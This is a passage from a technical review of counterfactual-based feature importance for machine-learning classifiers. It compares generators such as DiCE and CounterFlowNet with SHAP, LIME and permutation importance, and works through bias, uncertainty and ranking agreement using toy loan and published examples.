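These shares of reducible counterfactuals are minimum estimates. The check requires a guarantee that holds even when the unchanged features vary, which can mean keeping a change that could otherwise be undone. For 38 percent of Growing Spheres' counterfactuals for neural networks, the guarantee required fixing every feature, so the check could not detect any unnecessary change. Growing Spheres' low figures may therefore understate how many of its counterfactuals are reducible, but they may also be partly real, because a counterfactual just past the threshold can contain many small changes that are all necessary.

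### Which features they change

*CounterFlowNet* compares which features four generators change most often when explaining a neural network that predicts income from the Adult census data. DiCE, used here in a version that searches for nearby records, mostly changed age, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours, each of which accounted for more than 17 percent of its changes. CounterFlowNet, the paper's own generator, makes one change at a time and is trained to produce counterfactuals that are valid, close, plausible and sparse. It most often changed years of education (19.9 percent), age (18.3 percent) and occupation (15.4 percent).

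| Share of features changed | DiCE | CounterFlowNet |
|---|---|---|
| Eight categorical features | 5% | 27% |
| Four numerical features, by more than 5% of their range | 50% | 36% |

The average numerical feature changed ten times as often as the average categorical one with DiCE, but only 1.3 times as often with CounterFlowNet. *CounterFlowNet* treats DiCE's pattern as a bias that may hide useful changes to categorical features. That is plausible, but the comparison does not measure how much the network relies on each feature, so it cannot show which pattern describes the network better. It also comes from a single random seed.

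DiCE does not generally favor numerical features. In the DiCE library's own example on income data, which used random sampling and a different model, education and occupation had the highest global scores. DiCE's search algorithm also strongly affects how many features change. On a version of the Adult data with all features divided into categories, *CounterFlowNet* reports that DiCE's random search left 89 percent of features unchanged and its genetic search 41 percent. With 12 features, random search therefore changed about 1.3 features per counterfactual and genetic search about 7.

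Conti and colleagues tested how much the choice of generator affects CID, the score that compares changes that flip the prediction with changes that do not. When they replaced the random search with the genetic one, the two sets of top four features for diabetes patients had only 16 percent in common, far below the 50 percent expected by chance. Noise alone can't explain such low agreement, so the two searches must be systematically biased towards different features, and CID's comparison did not remove that bias.

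Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) benchmarked 14 generators on 18 datasets in *CEL* and found that none was best on every criterion. DiCE was among those that changed the fewest features, CADEX made the smallest changes, and PPCEF and CCHVAE were good at producing realistic records. Analysts who prioritize different properties will choose different generators, and may get different feature rankings. Furman and colleagues also warn that differences between published results may come from data splits, encodings and models instead of the generators.

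### How the settings change the scores

Even with one generator, the user has to choose settings. The review *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) points out that the results depend on the chosen quality criteria, and that researchers rarely justify how they combine these criteria.

How to measure distance is one such choice, because the numerical scales of different features, as Barocas and colleagues note, are rarely comparable. In the two-feature model from the section on counting, $x_1$ has a weight of 0.45 and $x_2$ a weight of 0.1. Suppose the distance adds up the changes, each divided by the feature's spread in the data. If the spreads are equal, the nearest counterfactual changes only $x_1$, so $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. If the spread of $x_2$ is more than 4.5 times that of $x_1$, the nearest counterfactual changes only $x_2$, and the scores are reversed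 even though the model is the same.

Categorical features can cause a similar problem. Keshtmand and colleagues converted categories to numbers for their FLEX experiments and acknowledge that this creates an artificial order that can bias distances. If road junction types are coded from 1 to 5, the distance from 1 to 5 is four times the distance from 1 to 2.

#### Diversity and the number of counterfactuals

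The toy classifier shows how DiCE's diversity term affects the scores. Let the distance be the number of changed features. If the user asks for one counterfactual, DiCE's loss is lowest for the one that changes $x_1$ alone. If the user asks for two, the result depends on $\lambda_2$, the weight on diversity, and $\lambda_1$, the weight on closeness:

- If $\lambda_2$ is less than about half of $\lambda_1$, the best solution repeats the same counterfactual, and $x_1$ scores 1.
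- Above that, the best solution adds a counterfactual that changes $x_2$ and either $x_3$ or $x_4$. The score of $x_1$ falls to 1/2, level with $x_2$.
- If $\lambda_2$ is more than 22 times $\lambda_1$, it pays to add an unnecessary change just to move the two further apart, so even $x_5$ can get a positive score.

Diverse counterfactuals may also contradict each other. In one example from *CounterFlowNet*, a model rates a 45-year-old borrower as high risk. The borrower has paid 30 to 59 days late once and has never paid 60 to 89 days late. One counterfactual is a 21-year-old with no late payments. The other is a 56-year-old who has paid late three times in each of those ranges. Age and the number of payments 30 to 59 days late both get a change-frequency score of 1, although each rises in one counterfactual and falls in the other.

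#### Frozen and correlated features

Freezing a feature, so that the generator cannot change it, affects the other features' scores too. If $x_1$ is frozen in the toy classifier, the remaining irreducible counterfactuals change $x_2$ together with either $x_3$ or $x_4$. The score of $x_2$ rises from 0.67 to 1, and those of $x_3$ and $x_4$ rise from 0.33 to 0.5.

The effect can be milder on real data. *CounterFlowNet* describes a test on the Adult data in which sex, race, native country and marital status were fixed, and age and education could only increase. After retraining under these limits, the generator changed 49 percent of numerical features, up from 41 percent, and 25 percent of categorical features, down from 28 percent.

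Correlated features can distort change counts in the same way that they distort CID's scores. Suppose that in the toy example people with higher incomes almost never rent. A generator that returns only realistic applicants would then change renting ($x_5$) whenever it changes income ($x_2$). If it otherwise returned the three irreducible counterfactuals, renting would score 0.67, the same as income, even though the bank ignores whether applicants rent. A generator that treats the features as independent would avoid this error, but it might return applicants with combinations of features that rarely occur.

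### Choosing the generator on purpose

One could reply that the generator is supposed to affect the scores. Keshtmand and colleagues present FLEX as having the advantage that users can tailor the scores to practical constraints by choosing counterfactuals that are sparse, feasible or actionable. For an applicant who has nothing to offer as security, freezing $x_1$ is sensible. Income then correctly ranks first, because every remaining irreducible way to reverse the refusal includes a higher income.

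The reply works when the score is meant as advice, but not when it is meant to show what the model used. A bank could keep the lack of security out of its principal reasons by freezing $x_1$, without changing the model. An auditor would need to know the generator, the distance, the frozen features and the random seed to reproduce the ranking.

A developer might also influence counterfactuals through the choice of model. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) reports that replacing only the final classifier on a fixed representation changed the counterfactual results but left accuracy largely the same. The experiments measured whether a local search could flip the prediction and how far it had to move. They did not test deliberate deception or rank features, so they only suggest that a developer could pick an accurate model with convenient counterfactuals.

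### Retrained models and similar applicants

Equally accurate models can also differ unintentionally. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that such models often have conflicting feature scores, so the problem is not specific to counterfactuals. In the biodegradation data, for example, the XGBoost model and the neural network are both about 87 percent accurate on the test data, but the formal explanations change an average of 2.67 features for XGBoost and 1.15 for the neural network. An exact solver did the search in both cases, so most of this difference probably comes from the models. A ranking should change when the model does, so a difference between two models' rankings is not necessarily an error by the generator.

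Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026) note in *AVCG* that counterfactuals often stop working after retraining, which is a practical problem for a bank that updates its model. They propose a generator that takes a whole distribution of plausible models into account, so its counterfactuals should remain valid for longer. But importance scores based on them would describe what those models have in common, which may not be what led the bank's current model to refuse a particular applicant.

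Counterfactuals can also change when the applicant's data changes slightly. *CONFEX* (2025) calls this sensitivity and measures it by making small changes to the query instance. If clearing a debt and earning more would both lead to approval and are almost equally small changes, a small difference in income could decide which one the generator returns. With only one counterfactual per person, two nearly identical applicants could get opposite importance scores.

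Across ten datasets, *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) found that counterfactuals were more consistent for inputs with high aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or overlap in the data. This may be because such inputs often lie near the decision boundary, where the smallest change that crosses it is easy to find. If so, feature rankings are least stable for the applicants whom the model refuses most confidently.

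*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that if we know only that a model's output is continuous, a single counterfactual without a guarantee of stability tells us nothing, in a precise statistical sense, about the model's behaviour elsewhere. The output could cross the threshold at that one point and return immediately. Real models are rarely so erratic, but the result favours explanations that cover a region, as the formal explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues do. In their explanations for XGBoost, 58 percent of the features could on average take any value without affecting the new prediction.

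### Random seeds and uncertain ranks

Conti and colleagues repeated their calculation 100 times for one diabetes patient and one heart patient. They found that CID's scores varied more than DiCE's change counts, and attributed this to the random generation of counterfactuals. They therefore averaged ten runs in their main comparisons. If the runs are independent, averaging reduces the random error by a factor of about 3.2. It doesn't remove the difference between random and genetic search, because an average of many runs still reflects the bias of the generator used.

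Repeated runs measure how much a score depends on chance in the search. The standard deviation across inputs is easy to confuse with this. In the FLEX analysis of 200 severe traffic accidents, the top two features, driving experience (0.34) and the cause of the accident (0.33), had standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.23. These mainly show how much the scores differ from one accident to another, although Keshtmand and colleagues describe the standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty. It could be large even if the average were known exactly.

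The uncertainty of the average is the standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\frac{0.24}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.017, \qquad \frac{0.23}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.016$$

If the two features' scores are uncorrelated, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{0.017^2 + 0.016^2} \approx 0.023$$

The observed difference of 0.01 is less than half of this, so the order of the top two features is not established. Both scores come from the same accidents and may be correlated, which would change the calculation. But if the rounded scores are exact, the correlation would have to be about 0.95 for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level. With no correlation, about 4,200 accidents would be needed for a difference of this size to be significant.

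Other parts of the ranking are much more certain. Road surface type came last with a score of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.13, about 12 standard errors below driving experience. In the loan data, the gap between the applicant's credit score (0.76) and the length of the loan (0.20) is even larger.

Some of the spread in local scores across accidents is also noise from the search, because each score comes from only ten counterfactuals. If these were independent draws, chance would account for about a third of the variance in the scores for driving experience.

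None of these calculations would reveal a bias in the generator. In the threeOf9 data, the method of Wachter and colleagues changed all nine features every time it succeeded. The standard deviation and standard error of every score would therefore be 0, even though the model ignores six of the nine features. To detect such errors, an analyst has to repeat the ranking with a different generator or check whether the counterfactuals are irreducible.

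## How far the rankings agree with SHAP and LIME

In published comparisons, the agreement between counterfactual-based rankings and those of SHAP or LIME ranges from almost perfect to slightly negative. Agreement tends to be high when one feature dominates the model. SHAP and LIME sometimes disagree with each other just as much, so low agreement is not unique to counterfactual-based rankings.

### Three measures of agreement

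The simplest measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation between two methods' scores, which is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line and about 0 if they are unrelated. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same calculation to the features' ranks, so only the order of the scores matters. The third measure is the share of the top $k$ features that the two rankings have in common.

Score correlation and rank correlation can give different impressions of the same data. Keshtmand and colleagues report that FLEX, their extended change count, produces nearly the same results as SHAP for the 11 features of their loan data. The correlation of the scores in their table is 0.99, but the rank correlation is only 0.75. Both methods score the applicant's credit score far above every other feature, which almost determines the score correlation by itself. Both also rank the length of the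 loan second and its amount third. The rank correlation among the remaining eight features is only about 0.3, but their order hardly matters because none of them changed in more than 8 percent of the counterfactuals.

FLEX's global ranking of severe accidents in Addis Ababa has no such dominant feature:

| Feature | FLEX rank | SHAP rank |
|---|---|---|
| Driving experience | 1 | 3 |
| Cause of accident | 2 | 2 |
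| Type of junction | 3 | 1 |
| Type of collision | 4 | 6 |
| Vehicle movement | 5 | 4 |
| Weather conditions | 6 | 7 |
| Pedestrian movement | 7 | 9 |
| Light conditions | 8 | 5 |
| Road surface type | 9 | 8 |

If $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $j$ and there are $m$ features without ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 28}{9 \times 80} \approx 0.77$$

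Two random rankings of nine features would agree this well only about once in a hundred tries. The same three features lead both rankings, which would happen by chance once in 84 tries. For this model, counting changes and computing SHAP values lead to similar conclusions about the whole dataset. The rankings differ most on light conditions, which SHAP places fifth and FLEX places eighth.

Two rankings can share top features by chance, so researchers need to compare their overlap with what a random ranking would produce. If one ranking of $m$ features is random, each feature in the other ranking's top $k$ has a $k/m$ probability of also being in the random top $k$, so the expected overlap is $k/m$. For the top four of eight features, that is 50 percent. Random rankings would also share three or more of their top four about a quarter of the time, so a single comparison is weak evidence of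 agreement, and researchers need to average over many inputs.

### Adult-Income, LendingClub and German-Credit

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues made the first broad comparison, using Adult-Income and LendingClub, with eight features each, and German-Credit, with 20. They computed change-frequency scores from counterfactual sets of several sizes, produced with DiCE and with the generator of Wachter and colleagues. They took the absolute values of the LIME and SHAP scores, averaged each feature's scores over 200 test inputs, and correlated the averages between methods.

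All four methods agreed well on the LendingClub dataset. One of its features is a grade that the lending company assigns to each loan, based on the borrower's credit score and other factors. LIME ranked this grade first for 98 percent of the test inputs and SHAP for 73 percent. Any reasonable method should rank this grade highly, so LendingClub is a fairly easy test of agreement.

On Adult-Income, LIME and SHAP agreed closely with each other, but their agreement with the counterfactual-based scores fell as the number of counterfactuals grew. Larger sets of counterfactuals tend to change more of the features that LIME ranks low. For example, weekly working hours came sixth in LIME's average ranking, but with four counterfactuals per person, Wachter and colleagues' generator changed working hours almost as often as LIME's top three features. DiCE changed them almost twice as often as sex, which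 LIME ranked fourth.

The rankings disagreed most on German-Credit. The correlation between the DiCE-based scores and those of LIME or SHAP stayed below 0.25 for every number of counterfactuals, and it could turn negative as the number grew. For 98 percent of the test inputs, DiCE's top two features were the number of existing credits at the bank and the number of people the applicant has to support. LIME ranked them 13th and 18th. With Wachter and colleagues' generator, the most important feature was the credit amount, which LIME ranked 16th.

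Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues suspect that the number of features is responsible, since a model with 20 features offers more ways to change a prediction without changing the features LIME and SHAP rank highest. That can't be the whole explanation, because the scores from the other generator correlated moderately with LIME and SHAP on the same data. Those scores correlated better with LIME and SHAP than with the DiCE-based scores, although both sets of counterfactual-based scores use the same formula. The choice of generator therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between counting changes and using LIME or SHAP.

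DiCE's diversity term may be one cause, since the other generator has none. Changing its weight from 1.0 to 0.5 or 0.25 made little difference, with correlations above 0.96 between the resulting scores on every dataset, but Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues did not report results with the term switched off. The stability of the scores also makes random noise an unlikely cause. The same two features lead for 98 percent of applicants, which is odd because applicants presumably differ in what counts for or against them. The model may really be that sensitive to both features, or DiCE may select them because they are easy to change. Changing only those two features and checking how often the prediction flips would help to separate these explanations.

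How SHAP was set up may also have contributed. To save time, the researchers used a single background input containing the median value of each feature, and they acknowledge that this may limit SHAP. If most applicants have the median number of existing credits, SHAP will score that feature 0 for them and almost inevitably rank it low, while DiCE can still change it.

#### Averages and individual inputs

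The correlations describe averages over 200 inputs, which can hide disagreements on individual inputs. When Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues compared each feature's rank input by input, they found significant differences for most features, even between LIME and SHAP. On Adult-Income, LIME consistently ranked marital status and sex higher than SHAP did, while SHAP tended to rank type of employer, race and occupation higher. DiCE's ranks differed from LIME's for every feature, and from SHAP's for every feature except marital status.

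Meulemeester and colleagues found something similar in their logistic regression. SHAP and LIME gave the features similar average scores, but SHAP's individual scores clustered near zero, while LIME's were often large. Two methods can therefore have highly correlated global scores and still give the same refused applicant different reasons.

### The hospital case study

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues also studied a larger model, which predicts whether a patient in an emergency department will be admitted to the hospital. It is a neural network with two hidden layers, trained on about 252,000 records. Of its 222 features, 13 describe how severe the patient's condition was on arrival (triage), nine are demographic, and 200 record whether the patient has a particular complaint, such as chest pain. The network's precision and recall were both 0.81.

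LIME and SHAP scores had almost no correlation on this model. The DiCE-based scores correlated more with LIME's than with SHAP's, the reverse of the usual pattern on the smaller datasets. With six or eight counterfactuals per patient, the DiCE-based scores had no correlation with SHAP's.

The median background used for SHAP probably explains part of its disagreement with DiCE. For any complaint that fewer than half the patients have, the median value is "absent". A patient without the complaint matches the background, so SHAP gives the complaint a score of 0 even if adding it would change the prediction. DiCE can add the complaint, and each addition counts towards the complaint's score. This fits the finding that SHAP gave most complaints scores close to 0, while DiCE changed more of them as the number of counterfactuals grew. However, DiCE scores based on large sets of counterfactuals are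 less dependable, because DiCE found a full set of eight valid and distinct counterfactuals for only 53 of the 200 patients.

The three methods also favored different groups of features. Triage features came out as most important with DiCE, complaints with LIME, and demographic features with SHAP. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues warn that an analyst who used only LIME might judge the model fair, because complaints seem to drive its predictions. The other two methods suggest that details such as race, gender and insurance status matter as well. (Some of these may be legitimate medical signals, as the researchers point out.)

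These group comparisons use average ranks, which can mislead when the groups differ so much in size. Complaints make up 200 of the 222 features, so without ties their average rank must lie between 100.5 and 122.5 in any ranking. Two methods can therefore give complaints similar average ranks and still disagree about which complaints matter. The average can be much worse only if many features tie, because Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues gave all tied features the lowest rank in the tie. SHAP's near-zero scores make ties likely, which may be why complaints rank so much lower with SHAP than with DiCE or LIME.

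The developers of an earlier XGBoost model for the same admissions problem kept its most informative features, which included five of the nine demographic features and six of the 13 triage features, but only eight of the 200 complaints. This selection looks more like the rankings from DiCE and SHAP than LIME's, but it is only a hint about which groups matter, because the neural network may rely on other features.

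In the case study, when DiCE could change only one feature, changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about 26 percent of patients, that third-ranked feature was the Emergency Severity Index, a rating assigned by the triage nurse. The DiCE-based scores ranked it among the top ten features for more than 60 percent of patients. SHAP's top three features were in the expected order, with the first producing the most counterfactuals. For both methods, though, holding any one of the top three fixed did not reduce the number of counterfactuals DiCE could find by changing the other features.

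### Later comparisons

If the number of features alone caused the disagreement, models with more features should always show it. *Evaluating the Explainers* (Swamy, Krco and colleagues, 2022) studied neural networks that predict whether students will pass an online course. The networks use 42 measures of behavior for each week, such as the share of videos watched, so a ten-week course has 420 values to score. The researchers explained predictions for 100 students in each of five courses, using LIME, two versions of SHAP, DiCE and the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM), which, like DiCE, is based on changed inputs. They computed rank correlations for each student and averaged them.

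The DiCE-based scores were generally close to SHAP's here, and LIME was the outlier in every course. LIME concentrated importance on a few features in a few weeks, while the other methods spread it more widely. If most of LIME's 420 scores are 0 or close to 0, they cannot reproduce another method's detailed ranking, and that alone would lower the rank correlation.

CEM and DiCE often disagreed, although both start from changed inputs. In two of the courses, each correlated better with SHAP than with the other. This may be partly because their scores use different formulas. DiCE's score counts how often a feature's value changes, while Swamy and colleagues scored CEM by multiplying the size of the change by the feature's standard deviation.

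In the first course, the five methods' top-five lists together contained 13 different features. Five random lists from 42 features would contain about 20, or about 17 if the two SHAP versions had identical lists. So the methods agreed more than expected by chance, but not closely. Swamy and colleagues conclude that the choice of method affects the scores more than the choice of course does, even though each course had its own model. The 2025 thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, which includes the study, calls the disagreement "significant and systematic".

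Change counts and SHAP can also agree on the top features when there are nearly 200 features. Vlontzou, Athanasiou and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive interpretable machine learning framework for mild cognitive impairment*, used the volumes of 145 brain regions and 54 genetic variants to distinguish mild cognitive impairment from Alzheimer's disease. They generated one counterfactual for each person in the test set and counted how often each feature changed. The features that changed most often, including the volumes of the lateral ventricles and the right entorhinal area, also ranked highly in SHAP. This is encouraging for change counts, but agreement on the top features is little evidence of agreement on the order of the rest.

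#### CID and the level of chance

Conti and colleagues developed CID, a feature importance score based on distributions of changes. Across their test sets, they compared its top four features with those of SHAP, LIME and DiCE's change counts.

| Pair of methods | Diabetes | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME | 84% | 69% |
| DiCE and LIME | 71% | 71% |
| DiCE and SHAP | 67% | 53% |
| CID and SHAP | 57% | 33% |
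| CID and LIME | 53% | 35% |
| CID and DiCE | 46% | 35% |

For the eight features of the diabetes data, agreement by chance would be 50 percent. Given margins of error of three or four points, CID agrees with SHAP slightly more than chance and with the other two about as much as chance. The change counts show much higher agreement, at 67 and 71 percent, though still lower than the agreement between SHAP and LIME.

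The overlap expected by chance on the heart data depends on how many features Conti and colleagues used. The usual version of this dataset has 13, which would put chance at 31 percent, close to CID's overlaps of 33 to 35 percent. They must have used at least eight, because some variants of CID shared only 15 or 16 percent of their top four, and any two lists of four from seven features share at least 25 percent. Chance is therefore at most 50 percent, and at that level CID would agree with the other methods less than a random ranking would.

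Conti and colleagues interpret the low overlap as a sign that CID offers a complementary view of the model. That may be right, but noise would also produce low overlap. On the diabetes data, CID agreed better with SHAP than with versions of itself that used a different search method or density curve. A method's results need to be reproducible before its disagreement with other methods can count as a separate insight.

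### Permutation importance

Few studies compare counterfactual rankings directly with permutation importance. The clearest comparison is by Alfeo and colleagues, who tested BoCSoR on five public datasets with 16 to 36 features and six to 26 classes. BoCSoR's ranking was always fairly close to SHAP's, but it was very similar to the permutation importance ranking on one dataset and only loosely similar on another.

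The rankings should differ somewhat, since permutation importance measures lost accuracy. If a model's prediction often changes with a feature that is unrelated to the true outcome, that feature will appear in many counterfactuals. Yet shuffling it may reduce accuracy only slightly, because some predictions become wrong while others become right. Five datasets and one counterfactual-based method are too few to show how often this happens. For plain change counts such as DiCE's, the question is still largely open.

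### Why disagreement does not show which ranking is wrong

Two rankings can differ even when both are exact, because they can measure different things. For the toy classifier, we can compute the exact change-frequency scores over its three irreducible counterfactuals and the exact Shapley values of the prediction with all 32 inputs as the background. The correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.29, not much above the values for German-Credit, though their rank correlation is 0.69. The change-frequency score measures how many of the minimal ways to reverse the refusal involve each feature, while the Shapley value measures how much each feature contributes to the refusal compared with a random applicant.

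Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues explain the disagreement by associating counterfactuals with necessity and LIME and SHAP with sufficiency. They see it as a reason to use several methods together, not as a criticism of any of them. This argument is sound for the toy classifier, but it doesn't work as a general defense of the methods. It doesn't explain why DiCE and the generator of Wachter and colleagues disagreed on German-Credit, since both were supposed to measure how important each feature is for changing the prediction. It also doesn't explain why LIME and SHAP were uncorrelated on the hospital model, even though the researchers associate both with sufficiency.

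Disagreement is more informative when two methods estimate the same quantity. The two versions of SHAP in the study of online courses both approximate Shapley values, so a large difference between them would have meant that at least one was inaccurate, though the correlation could not have shown which.

Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. The two SHAP versions agreed closely in every course, as they should, but they would also have agreed if both had used the same unsuitable background. On LendingClub, all the methods could identify the loan grade as important and still be wrong about the other seven features.

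## Known errors in Shapley-based and perturbation-based rankings

SHAP, LIME and permutation importance have known errors, so a counterfactual-based ranking that agrees with them may still be wrong. The errors are easiest to see in models with only a few features, where anyone can check by hand which features the model uses.

### Filling in absent features

A Shapley value depends on the background dataset and on how the method draws replacement values from it. SHAP usually draws them independently of the features that are present. The alternative is to draw them conditionally, using only values that fit those features.

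Suppose a model outputs 1 for applicants with a low income and 0 for everyone else, ignoring whether they rent. Half the applicants have a low income, half rent, and 90 percent have either both features or neither. The query instance has a low income and rents.

| Replacement values | Low income | Renting |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If missing features are drawn conditionally on the known ones, learning that the applicant rents raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9. Renting therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.2, the average of 0.4 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, even though the model never uses it.

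Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues described such difficulties early, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). According to Lu's *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), they used a simple linear model to show that conditional draws fail to separate correlated features that the model responds to differently. Independent draws avoid this problem but can produce unrealistic inputs.

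Lu adds that a replacement value can itself push the output in one direction. In Lu's example, a language model classifies the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To score the word "plot", SHAP compares texts that contain it with texts that have another word in its place. The model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative, but replacing "plot" with "practice" raised this to 0.51. Removing "plot" therefore seems to make the review more negative, which lowers the word's score. Yet Lu's reference ranking puts "plot" second among the reasons for the negative prediction. Lu used a quantitative test to choose this ranking from several that language researchers had proposed, so it may not be right. To correct the scores, Lu reweights the replacements so that those carrying little information about the class count for more.

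Shapley values computed against counterfactuals, as in CF-SHAP, also depend on the background, because the counterfactuals are the background. Counting how often counterfactuals change each feature requires no background, but if the generator returns only realistic applicants, the counts can give renting undeserved credit, much as conditional draws do.

### What a score of zero means

A score of zero can have several meanings, which Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish in *Null importance*. A feature can be unimportant because the model's output never responds to it, because it is unrelated to the true outcome, or because it adds no information beyond the other features. Predictions might also be just as accurate without it, or intervening on it might not affect the outcome.

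Suppose a bank's data has two identical income columns and its model averages them. The output responds to each column, but neither adds information to the other. If the bank removed one column and retrained the model, accuracy would not fall, so a score based on retraining would be zero for both. Permutation importance would be positive for both without contradicting this result, because it shuffles one column and leaves the model as it is.

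The meaning of a zero Shapley value depends on the value function $v$. A feature that the model ignores always scores zero with independent draws, but may not with conditional draws, as the renting example showed. If $v(S)$ measures how accurately the features in $S$ predict the outcome, even a feature that adds nothing to the full set can have a positive score. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which $x_1$ influences $x_2$, $x_2$ influences $x_3$, and $x_3$ influences the outcome. Here $x_1$ adds nothing once $x_3$ is known, but it still gets credit in the orders where it comes before both $x_2$ and $x_3$.

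Nor does a score of zero prove that a feature has no effect, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Take a model with two yes-or-no features and a refusal threshold of 0.5:

| A | B | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0.55 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | Approve |
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | Refuse |

The query instance is the first row, and the background gives all four rows equal weight. If A joins first, the expected output falls from 0.60 to 0.55. If A joins second, it rises from 0.50 to 0.55. These changes cancel, so A's Shapley value is 0, although changing A alone reverses the refusal. B's value is −0.05, although changing B has no effect on this applicant. Counting avoids the error here because the only counterfactual changes A and not B. Raskutti and colleagues know of no evidence that cancellation is frequent in practice, at least for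 the causal version of Shapley values.

They also compared methods on ten kinds of synthetic data, each with six structured features and twelve of pure noise. On data with chains like the one above, SAGE, which computes Shapley values of predictive accuracy, did worst. It gave importance to the intermediate links, which add nothing once the last link is known. On pairs of near-identical features, permutation importance scored both members highly, while a method that retrains the model without each feature in turn gave little importance to either.

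MinShap, a proposed fix, uses a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average contribution. It correctly gave the intermediate links no importance. But it also gave zero importance to every feature in the data where features mattered only in combination, because each one contributes nothing until its partner is added. The comparison did not include LIME or any counterfactual-based score.

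A change-frequency score of zero is at least as ambiguous, because the model may not use the feature, the user may have frozen it, or other features may have been easier for the generator to change.

### Unrealistic inputs

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that shuffling one column of a dataset can produce records of retired children. The model was trained on no such records, so its output for them may be arbitrary. SHAP has the same problem when it draws feature values independently, as does LIME when it alters features independently.

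For example, suppose two agencies estimate each applicant's debt, their estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and the model's output is

$$0.4 + 5(x_1 - x_2)$$

The model outputs 0.4 for every real applicant. But for an applicant whose debt is 1 when the average is 0.5, SHAP gives the first estimate a score of +2.5 and the second −2.5. Each score is about six times as large in magnitude as the model's output.

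#### Restricting the permutations

Borgonovo and colleagues propose shuffling only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. Their main method has four steps:

1. Convert every feature to a bell-shaped scale by matching quantiles, so that a median income becomes 0.
2. Predict the feature of interest from the others and record the prediction errors.
3. Shuffle these errors across the dataset and add them back to the predictions.
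4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

If the features are jointly Gaussian on the bell-shaped scale (a Gaussian copula), the new inputs follow the same distribution as the real ones. A second method replaces the shuffled values with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies that preserve the correlations between features.

They first tested both methods on data with ten features and a known linear formula. Features $x_1$ to $x_5$ had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients from 0 to 1.5. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, their true importance fell from 0.17 to 0.03, slightly below that of a feature with a coefficient of 0.5. Ordinary permutation importance still scored $x_1$ and $x_2$ near 0.17 with a linear model and a neural network, and even higher with a random forest. The restricted methods came close to the true values for the linear model and the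 neural network but were more variable for the random forest.

However, this "true importance" assumes restricted permutations. A linear model that has learned the formula responds to $x_1$ as strongly as to $x_3$, so ordinary permutation importance is correct for that model when it scores them alike. The restricted score instead measures what $x_1$ adds to $x_2$. Only the random forest's inflated scores look like a distortion caused by unrealistic inputs.

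The results on 506 records of Boston house prices are harder to dismiss. A linear regression with pairwise interactions predicted the test data well ($R^2$ of 0.92). Ordinary permutation importance ranked the share of land zoned for large plots first, with a score of about 220. The variance of house prices is only 84, so shuffling this feature made the model much less accurate than predicting the average price for every house. With restricted permutations, the score fell to 0.72, and property tax and access to highways ranked highest. The knockoff method reduced the score only to 54, so it did not fully solve the problem.

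SHAP had a similar problem with this model. For one house with a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), property tax got a score of 448. Some of the artificial inputs used to compute that score had predicted prices around −1,000. Across all houses, highway access had scores as low as −400. Property tax and highway access are strongly correlated in this dataset, so their large opposite scores may mostly cancel, as they do in the example with two debt estimates. The random forest was much less affected, probably because it averages prices from the training data and cannot predict a price outside their range.

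Counterfactual-based scores can share this error. In the debt example, raising one estimate by 0.03 moves the output across a threshold of 0.5 to 0.55, although no real applicant has two different estimates. A generator that returns only existing records would avoid such inputs, and counting how often each feature changes across those records would not require any other inputs. But CF-SHAP would still mix the applicant's values with those of the records, so it could evaluate unrealistic combinations.

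### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors judge importance scores by a logical standard. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose change can reverse that decision. By this standard, SHAP can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. A classifier with four binary features is enough to show it:

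$$F(x) = 1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad x_4 = 0 \text{ OR } (x_1 \text{ AND } x_2 \text{ AND } x_3)$$

In loan terms, the bank refuses everyone who is not already a customer ($x_4 = 0$). It also refuses customers who combine a low income, a short credit history and high debt. The query instance is a customer with all three problems, so fixing any one of them would lead to approval. Ceasing to be a customer would never lead to approval, alone or combined with other changes. The SHAP scores below explain the prediction, with all 16 inputs as the background.

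| Feature | Relevant | SHAP | Share of minimal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Yes | 0.23 | 1/3 |
| Short credit history | Yes | 0.23 | 1/3 |
| High debt | Yes | 0.23 | 1/3 |
| Existing customer | No | −0.27 | 0 |

The common practice of ranking features by absolute value puts the irrelevant feature $x_4$ first. Every input that the bank approves has $x_4 = 1$, and so does this applicant, so no counterfactual for the applicant can change $x_4$. Change counts and Shapley values computed against counterfactuals are therefore zero for $x_4$, regardless of the generator used.

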